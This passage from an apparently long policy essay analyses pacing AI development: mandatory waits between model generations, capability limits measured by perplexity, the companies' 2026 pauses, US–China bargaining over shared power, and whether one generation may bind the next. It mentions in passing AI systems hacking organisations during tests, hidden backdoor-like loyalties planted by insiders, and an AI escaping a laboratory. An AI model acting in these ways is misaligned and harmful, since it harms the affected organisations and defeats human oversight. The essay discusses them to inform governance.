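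Suppose each generation takes *b* days to build and must then wait *w* days before it helps with the next. If work on the next generation begins only when the wait ends, there can be at most

365 ÷ (*b* + *w*)

generations a year.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
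| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however short training becomes. The rule slows development most when an intelligence explosion would otherwise be fastest. A company that could build a new model every week would go from 52 generations a year to four or five.

The effect today would be smaller than the top row suggests. The wait removes only the help of the newest model. People and older models could keep working on the next system, so a company that takes three months to train a model might lose little time.

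It also doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Four generations in a year would make AI research 16 times as efficient if each doubled its efficiency, and 10,000 times as efficient if each multiplied it by ten. A company that faces the same wait after a large step as after a small one has a reason to take large steps, which are the hardest for safety researchers to follow. The fifth principle is meant to address this, but it needs thresholds that nobody has set yet.

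Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in very small steps, since the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten successive improvements of 5% make a model 63% better, although none of them might count as significant. To close this gap, a regulator could compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with the one just before it.

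Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day wait. Amodei argues that even this short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and he may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The article also cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If humanity were six generations of AI models from losing control, he calculates, one such wait per generation would delay disaster by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

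The same calculation gives a better result for the proposed law. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants. This assumes, as Häggström's figure does, that nothing else advances during the waits, so the real gain would be smaller. An agency could extend the waits, but only if it noticed the danger within 90 days.

Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if the others don't, and tell the public why. If American companies are a few months apart, as Amodei says, a leader that stopped alone would hold back the frontier by only a few months. Häggström's strategy therefore depends mostly on the hope that such a dramatic step would persuade governments to stop the other companies.

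### Limits relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. OpenAI wants to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds.

OpenAI's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. People could get what they asked for and still lose the ability to decide anything important, because they could no longer judge the system's advice.

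Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the limits to depend at first on alignment and on how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Later, he writes, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI does not explain whether society would decide through legislatures, citizens' assemblies or some other means.

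A limit on AI capability could still allow living people much of the benefit Bostrom describes. If AI slightly better than the best scientists could cure most diseases, there would be less reason to risk building anything stronger. But if ending ageing takes a far more powerful system, people would die because of the limit. Nobody knows how capable AI must be to make these medical advances, or how much of medicine's slowness comes from trials that greater intelligence cannot speed up.

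Regulators need a measure of intelligence to enforce a limit. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its ability from this kind of prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

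OpenAI's internal pretraining scores, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models below 0.80 were suddenly much better at mathematics and cyberattacks, and at around 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems consistently. Such jumps in ability make it hard to choose a safe limit in advance, because the next jump may come just below the latest score.

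Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80. If one company's method splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the first model scores 0.80 per token and the second scores 1.00. The companies could correct for this by measuring error per character. They would also need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and to keep it secret.

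A more serious weakness is that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer, so a cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of it. One advantage of perplexity over a limit on computing power is that it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as larger training runs.

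### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have already slowed down on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 28 September it also halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

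Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the training delay, though Anthropic had disclosed in July that its systems had hacked three organisations during tests.

The company used the time to strengthen its defences against theft of the model and to improve alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it moved dozens of engineers to safety work, began to move over 100 more, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued throughout, according to Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

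It is hard to estimate how much these pauses set a company back. OpenAI refers to "a real competitive cost" without giving a figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He considers six weeks substantial in such a close race. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead.

Investors did not seem to mind the pause, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that caution costs a company little money. The same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other companies, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, so some buyers may have been reacting to this instead of the pause.

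### Rivals who do not slow down

OpenAI complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A law that bound all American companies equally would remove much of the disadvantage to any one of them, but it could not bind Chinese companies.

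Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. If companies in both countries can build a generation of AI models in 90 days, and only the United States adds a 90-day wait per generation, the worst case is that American companies do no work on the next generation during the wait. They would then produce two generations a year while Chinese companies produce four. A six-month lead, which is two generations, would disappear in a year, and a twelve-month lead in two years. The extra time Amodei hopes for is therefore about as much as the United States could give up before losing its lead if China kept going at full speed.

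In reply, he proposes slowing China as well, by tightening controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. If those measures halved the pace in China, the lead would last as long as both policies did. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, partly because a country that catches up by following others may not then advance the frontier itself. The two governments have also begun to talk about AI safety.

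The AI Futures Project once described a plan in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. Its later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Evaluators and inspection methods developed for American companies would be useful in any later treaty, and China would have more reason to believe in American restraint if it could observe it.

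### Who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that rules written with the help of today's leading companies will keep new companies out, Freedom Bunker reports.

The second complaint is weaker than the first, because smaller developers would be exempt until they approached the frontier. But an agency that could extend a wait indefinitely would have great power over which company led. It might hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival proceed, or give the government a powerful system that nobody else could use. Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures, which would help if courts could enforce them quickly. Legislators could also require the agency to publish its reasons for each extension,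 and make each extension expire unless the agency renewed it.

Mowshowitz worries instead that the regulator would be too weak. He points out that Anthropic already prepares one safety document to satisfy California's law and another for its own use, and he expects less careful companies to treat risk reports as a formality. He also thinks the evaluators now inside the companies lack the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators may be unable to tell whether a company has begun using a new model to help design the next one during the waiting period.

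## Agreements made before the winner is known

Someone can still win a race to superintelligence after it has been slowed, and the winner could end up with more power than any state has ever had. Rivals therefore have a reason to agree in advance on what the winner may do, but only while each of them might still lose.

The philosopher John Rawls asked which rules people would choose behind an imaginary "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people are behind a real but partial veil now, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or when. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all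 power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. This incentive to agree lasts only until one country wins, because the winner gains nothing by sharing.

### How much each side would accept

The preference for a guarantee comes from diminishing returns. Bostrom and colleagues note that most people would much rather have power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none, even though the average number of lives is the same.

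A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a share equal its square root. Holding everything is then worth 1, a quarter is worth ½, and nothing is worth 0. If a party would win everything with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing, its expected value from racing is *p*. It prefers a guaranteed share *s* if √*s* is greater than *p*, so it accepts any share above *p*².

Suppose two rivals have 60% and 40% chances of winning everything, and each values a share of the total at the square root of that share. The first would do as well with a guaranteed 36% as by competing, and the second with a guaranteed 16%, which leaves 48% to bargain over. A guaranteed split of 60 to 40, for example, is worth 0.77 to the first instead of 0.6, and 0.63 to the second instead of 0.4.

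| Chances of winning | First party needs | Second party needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% and 40% | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 90% and 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% and 1% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% and 0% | 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last row, the loser would accept any offer, but the winner has no reason to make one. A party with a clear lead still has a reason. Even with a 90% chance of winning, it should be willing to give up almost a fifth of everything to insure itself against losing.

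Asked in September about working with China on AI, President Trump said "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). If he is not certain of winning, the square-root example gives him a reason to work with China. But he also said the race would have no second place, and the example's numbers are wrong for someone who really values power that way.

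### When there is nothing to bargain over

The next table still has two parties but changes the other assumptions. In the rows that include danger, the race has a 20% chance of destroying everything for both sides, and an agreement removes that risk.

| Assumption | First party needs | Second party needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is the square root of the share; chances are 60% and 40% | 36% | 16% | 52% |
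| Value is proportional to the share | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Value is the square of the share | 77% | 63% | 141% |
| Square root, but each side thinks it has an 80% chance | 64% | 64% | 128% |
| The same, with a 20% danger | 41% | 41% | 82% |
| Value is proportional, with a 20% danger | 48% | 32% | 80% |

An agreement is possible only if the smallest guaranteed shares of power the parties would accept add up to less than 100%. Parties that value power in proportion to their share gain nothing from a guarantee, and those that want all or nothing would rather gamble. Overconfidence can also rule out a deal. If two rivals each value power by the square root of their share, they can still agree when each thinks its chance of winning is 70%, but not when each thinks it is above about 71%.

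A shared danger makes an agreement possible again in two of these cases, because both sides lose something by racing. This works only if both sides believe the danger is real. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe and expects to build it first has no reason to make the agreement.

The square root probably understates how willing people should be to share wealth, because it makes extra wealth lose value more slowly than in any of the cases Charles Jones considered (a γ of ½, compared with his 1 to 3). Power between states is harder to judge. A country with 30% of the world's military strength may not feel 55% as secure as one with all of it if an enemy holds the other 70%.

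### Why the winner might break its word

Suppose the weaker party in the 60–40 example agrees to stop racing in return for 30%. That share is worth 0.55 to it, compared with 0.4 from racing. But once it stops, it can no longer win, and its rival, which had a reason to promise the share, no longer has a reason to hand it over. This is called a *commitment problem*. The weaker party should accept only if it thinks the chance of receiving its share is above 73% (0.4 ÷ 0.55).

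If both sides keep racing and promise only that the winner will share, neither gives up anything by trusting the other, but the agreement does nothing to make the race safer.

A smaller promise is easier to keep. If the value each side gets is the square root of its share, a winner who gives away 5% loses about 2.5% of the value of having everything, while the loser gains 22% of that value. Public opinion at home, or a little goodwill, might be enough to make a winner give up 5%, but probably not 40%.

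Even if both sides honor an agreement to divide today's wealth, the loser's share may also shrink over time. If the winner's economy starts with 70% of the total and doubles every year, while the loser's starts with 30% and doubles every two years, the loser will have about 1.3% after ten years. To keep its position, the loser would need access to the technology as well as a share of the proceeds.

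A winner's most reliable reason to keep its word is that the loser can still respond if it doesn't. The loser must therefore be able to see what the winner is doing and keep some leverage over it.

### Inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all the major countries would probably prefer a world without such weapons, if anyone could verify it. They hope AI will help, for instance by monitoring a site and reporting only whether it breaks the rules, which would keep the owner's other secrets private.

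A large data centre is easier to find than a biological laboratory, because it uses as much electricity as a city. But inspectors who count chips learn little about what the chips are doing, and a country can copy a finished model to a secret site.

Each side also learns from inspection who is ahead. This helps them reach an agreement if both are overconfident, but a side that learns it is almost certain to win may lose interest in one. Rivals who think the race is close therefore have a reason to settle the terms before opening their data centres to inspection.

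### Shared chips and data centres

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. No country can easily make the most advanced chips alone, because they depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on factories in Taiwan. This already gives several countries some leverage. If a leading country also kept half its computing power on its allies' territory, the allies could cut off electricity to those data centres when it broke a promise.

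This leverage weakens with time. A country that is refused new chips can keep using the ones it already has, and a country with superintelligence might need only a few years to build its own supply chain. It could also send soldiers to take over a data centre abroad. The recommendation covers only democracies, so it gives China no leverage over the United States.

American policy towards China aims at separation. The most advanced AI chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. If the controls raised America's chance of winning from 60% to 90%, the room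 for a bargain would fall from 48% to 18%. If China managed to make its own chips, the United States would have less to threaten it with later. The controls may still be right, for example if they allow more time for safety work, but they make a power-sharing agreement harder to reach.

### Checks on power at home

People within a country also can't yet be sure who stands to gain from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will work harder to keep and increase their power.

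This bargain has more room than one between two countries because there are more contenders. If ten factions each have a 10% chance of ending up in control, each should accept a guaranteed 1% share, leaving 90% still to divide. A constitution that divides power is a good deal for all of them, as long as none is sure of winning.

People other than generals could also take over an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways, including hidden instructions that insiders put into the AI and a "self-coup" by leaders already in office. A frontier AI company might even build its own army. Legislators could require officials from more than one branch of government to approve major orders to AI forces, and have independent experts search the systems for hidden loyalties. They could also make sure that courts and opposition parties have AI as capable as the president's.

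Each of these has a weakness. A leader can put supporters in all the offices whose approval is needed. Testers may miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only after a particular signal. Giving more people access to powerful AI makes a coup harder, but it can also enable more people to design biological weapons, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access with exceptions for such knowledge.

### AI systems as enforcers

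The "treaty bots" described earlier would enforce an agreement directly, and two countries could also build their automated armies to obey it. AI might also help them reach the agreement. Negotiators often fail because a good deal would require them to reveal something that weakens their position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate, and the two delegates would share their sides' secrets with each other. They would then report only the agreed terms and forget everything else.

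The main difficulty is timing, because both sides have to be confident that the enforcer is aligned and has no hidden instructions, and the methods for establishing that may not exist until the race is nearly over. The side that develops them first is also likely to be winning, so the loser would have to trust the winner's work. The enforcer offers little protection if either side can replace it, but making it impossible to replace would mean that it goes on enforcing a bad agreement.

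### People who cannot win

In the bargaining example, a country with a 1% chance of winning would settle for a hundredth of a percent, and one with no chance would have nothing to bargain with. Most countries and nearly all individuals are in the latter position. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore suit both of them and leave out most of the world.

Bostrom and colleagues supply a different reason to include everyone. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. Nobody could compensate her afterwards if the risk killed her. They do not argue for any particular division of wealth, but ask how superintelligence should change whatever view a reader already holds. Their answer has three parts:

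- **Universal benefit.** Everyone exposed to the risk should get some of the gains.
- **Magnanimity.** When a tiny fraction of total resources is enough to achieve something that many people value, somebody should pay for it.
- **Continuity.** The change should not concentrate wealth and power, or shuffle them at random, far beyond what people now accept.

The second principle depends on growth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, so this would take about 210 years at the usual pace, or 21 years at ten times that pace. For a state that rich, it might hardly matter whether it gave away 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something.

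Continuity is more controversial because it protects people who are already rich. Someone with very little would gain on average from a random reshuffling of wealth. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, not for a few poor people to trade places with the rich. Still, almost anyone has reason to accept the first two principles, while continuity appeals mainly to people who like the present distribution or fear chaos.

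In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies commit now, by contract, to give away part of any future profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. The rate would rise in steps, like an income tax. For example, a company might promise 1% of annual profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of those between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If it made a $2 trillion profit in a year, it would owe $209 billion.

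A company that puts the chance of a windfall year at one in a thousand gives up an expected $209 million by signing the pledge, which may be a reasonable price for the goodwill of governments and employees. At a chance of one in ten, the same pledge costs about $21 billion. The best time to ask companies to sign is therefore while they still think the windfall is very unlikely.

Courts would have to enforce the contract against what might be the most powerful organisation in the world. The company could also move its profits to an affiliate that never signed, or use its best AI systems internally and report very little profit. The clause shares money but not control, so it would not stop a company that wanted to govern. It is more useful against ordinary greed, if the law still works.

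### The atomic bomb

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union on controlling the atomic bomb before anyone had one. They refused, and also agreed to have someone make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians.

By June 1946 the United States had used two bombs and was the only country able to make more. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards. It would carry out inspections, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then work out the controls.

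Ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The United States offered to put atomic energy under international control even though it had built the bomb first, apparently because many of its advisers expected its monopoly to be short. A country with a temporary lead still does not fully know who will end up ahead. The two sides disagreed about who had to trust the other first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. A series of small exchanges might have reduced the risk to both, but Stalin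 may not have wanted any agreement that left him without a bomb. Nobody knows whether approaching the Soviet Union earlier, as Bohr proposed, would have gone better. The Outer Space Treaty, which governments signed before anyone could profit from the Moon, suggests that agreeing early can help.

### Promises by AI companies

Anthropic made a public promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

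Anthropic's pledge to pause was easy to make in 2023, when its models were far from the most serious dangers. It became harder to keep once the models were closer to those dangers and rivals were only months behind, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. A defender of Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would have given the lead to a less careful developer. If so, the original promise was badly designed. A promise to stop if named competitors also stop is easier to keep, but it achieves nothing if every company waits for the others to stop first. Anthropic did delay the training of its next model in November, but it made that decision at the time rather than to keep an earlier promise.

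On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Elon Musk for xAI and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four requirements the six companies agreed to. Each company must monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical weapons, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports.

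Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord with six tech companies "morally binding". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that it sets no consequences for companies that break it, and that law professor Kimberlee Weatherall complained that it lets companies "define what counts as safety". Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already doing some of what it asks. The accord also doesn't cover sharing profits or what a company may do if it wins. It is an easy test of whether rivals will accept any shared constraints.

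The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that even the signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Companies that wanted to bind themselves more tightly might need a law that allowed it. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", though Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of them.

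On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January as well. The deadlines give outsiders something definite to check, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

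### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, whose statements differ mainly over whether to call the technology "super intelligence" or AI. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

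A warning channel avoids the commitment problem almost entirely. If an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and starts attacking American networks, China benefits from telling Washington that the attack was an accident. Neither country has to give up any power, and each has a reason to keep using the channel as long as it fears an accidental war.

Trump and President Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that both countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision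 to use nuclear weapons, so only the extension to other major operations is new.

Both governments want to control their own weapons, so they have a reason to keep this promise in peacetime. In a war, one side might win battles by letting its AI act without waiting for approval, and its enemy could not easily detect this. Even an inspector would have trouble distinguishing an officer who considers each decision from one who approves everything the system recommends.

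*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi has called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation", a position that might be expected of a country that is behind. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the military agreement did not conflict with this. He is right, because the agreement does not affect who wins or what the winner may do.

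Trump assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. An agreement about superintelligence would have to bind whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives, and a personal understanding between two leaders cannot do that. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the public agenda is mostly about tariffs.

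## What right one generation has to decide for the next

An agreement that outlives Trump and Xi would bind people who had no say in it, including everyone born after the signing. A law gets part of its authority from the people who live under it, because they can vote on it, campaign against it or at least leave the country. People who aren't born yet can't do any of this when the agreement is made. If people alive now make the rules for superintelligence or space impossible to change, they govern later generations without their consent, much as an empire governs a colony.

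Later generations can't consent to what people alive now decide about superintelligence, including a decision to build it without rules. They could repeal a treaty more easily than they could undo a takeover. Their lack of consent is therefore a reason to prefer whatever leaves them most able to change course, which will sometimes be a rule.

### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison on 6 September 1789 that nobody seemed ever to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and take what it produces but may not use it up, and that the dead have no rights over it. He argued that if a man could oblige his heirs to pay all his debts, he could spend several future generations' income from his land during his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

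Jefferson used this principle to calculate how long a law could rightly last. From a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Most of the people who had agreed to a law would be dead by then, so he argued that every public debt, law and constitution should lapse at that point. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

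A singularity could change this calculation. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to the 1,400 years in Bostrom's example, half of today's adults would still be alive after about 970 years, and Jefferson's rule would let them bind newcomers until then. If digital minds could vote, they might outnumber the original voters within months. Jefferson assumed a stable population, in which newcomers become half of the adults just as half of the original adults have died, so he didn't have to choose whether to count deaths or arrivals. His principle seems to favour counting arrivals, but that would give power to whoever could make the most copies of digital minds.

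Jefferson also listed things a later generation may cancel, such as perpetual monopolies, hereditary offices and land given to the church for ever. By the same reasoning, it could cancel a company's permanent claim to a distant star system. But a vote on Earth would achieve little if self-replicating machines were already defending the claim. Anyone who accepts Jefferson's principle therefore has a reason to forbid such claims in advance, even if the ban needs renewing every 19 years.

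In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that Jefferson's idea was a great one but not entirely compatible with human affairs. He argued that the living own the earth only in its natural state and owe something for the improvements the dead made to it. He also thought a generation could borrow for the benefit of its descendants, for instance to repel a conquest whose evils would last for many generations. The debt could fairly pass to those descendants, in his view, as long as it did not exceed what they had received.

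His other objections were practical. A government that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings, and new factions would form around each revision. If people did not agree on a renewal in time, there might be no government at all. Property would lose value as each renewal approached, since most property rights depend on laws that would be about to lapse.

Madison's test supports some lasting rules about AI. A limit on training dangerous models burdens later people, but if it prevents a takeover, the benefit to them far outweighs the burden. A treaty that gave the descendants of today's shareholders a permanent share of all income from space would fail the test.

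James Madison justified old laws by "tacit assent", meaning that people accept a law if they don't object to it. He argued that without tacit assent, even majority rule would not bind new members of society until each of them had agreed to it. But silence is evidence of assent only where people can safely object. Under a government with AI surveillance, people might be too afraid to object, and a company could train digital minds to approve of the rules that govern them.

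Madison wrote that he would still be pleased to see the United States proclaim Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" to stop the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors, but he had little hope that it would.

### Self-restraint that makes choice possible

The political theorist Jon Elster defended constitutions on different grounds in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He briefly gives up some freedom and gets where he wants to go. A country might similarly forbid its government to suspend elections because it expects to be tempted to do so during a crisis.

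Elster came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitution-makers often want to bind other people, such as their opponents or successors, rather than themselves.

The strength of this objection to a rule about AI depends on how soon a singularity comes. At the death rate of 0.75% a year used earlier, about 93% of the people alive today will still be alive in ten years. If they commit now to a waiting period for new models, they will mostly bind themselves, and they have good reason to expect temptation. In a thousand years, the same rule would bind only other people, unless superintelligence had ended ageing. Ulysses also told his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the island. A rule about AI could likewise end when a particular danger is over.

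Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, defended constitutional rules even when they bind people who did not make them. In a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy, he compared these rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict speakers but also let them say things they otherwise could not. People who inherit working courts and elections can use them to decide other matters without first having to agree on how to decide. Holmes also argued that a constitution can protect later generations from one another, for example by helping a third generation avoid being sold into slavery by the second.

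The best argument for a rule meant to outlast a singularity is that it could protect the freedom of many generations by limiting that of one. People in 2040, for example, might be able to lock in their values for everyone after them, and a rule made in 2027 could stop them.

Holmes's defence covers only rules that keep later choices possible, such as a ban on launching settlement probes without wide agreement, or a requirement that AI armies stop obeying a government whose mandate has expired. It does not cover a treaty that divides up the galaxies or a moral code built permanently into every AI system, however good its designers believe the code to be.

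### The long reflection

Some philosophers would extend the idea of keeping options open to the whole world. They propose a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, would debate what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Ord gives it a central place in *The Precipice* (2020). In his version, people would carry on with ordinary life, and before each irreversible step they would need to be confident only about the broad shape of what they were aiming at, even if moral philosophy was unfinished.

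The proposal would leave the largest decisions to people who know more than we do. It would also allow time to hear new arguments and people who have had little influence so far.

But somebody has to enforce the wait. If 190 countries are still reflecting and one launches probes, that country has decided for everyone. Hanson's worry, described earlier, that the enforcer could take over becomes more serious the more activities the wait covers. Inspectors might be able to watch for a few specific acts, such as launches out of the solar system, without controlling much else. A ban on every irreversible change would require something close to a world government.

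Waiting is also a choice, and some people lose by it. Delaying the probes by 50 years would do almost no harm, but delaying superintelligence by 50 years could deprive about half of the people now alive of any benefit from it. People who were rich or powerful when the wait began would probably stay so, while a poor country that had hoped to grow with the help of AI would stay poor.

Prolonged deliberation might also entrench the people who run it. They would choose the speakers, decide which proposals were ready for a vote, and lose their positions when the period ended. The voting rule also affects how long the wait lasts. Suppose 20 groups of countries must approve the end of the wait, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If all 20 have to agree, a vote succeeds only 12% of the time. If 14 are enough, it almost always succeeds. A unanimity rule would also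 let a single group that benefited from the wait prolong it forever.

Advocates could meet part of this objection by proposing several short waits, each covering one kind of act and with its own end date. These would need less enforcement and create no permanent jobs, but an impatient majority could more easily end them too early.

### Expiry, review and repeal

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that the power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. Madison answered that the same obstacles can stop people from renewing a law they need.

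A small model shows that both were right. In it, changing the law requires three bodies to agree, such as two chambers and a president, and each independently has the same chance of favouring a particular rule.

| Chance that each body favours the rule | Rule survives if it lasts until repeal | Rule survives if it needs renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% |

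Jefferson's complaint applies to the last row, where a rule that nearly everyone in power dislikes still has a 27% chance of surviving because all three bodies must agree to repeal it. Madison's complaint was that an expiry date can end a popular rule, which has a 27% chance of happening in the first row.

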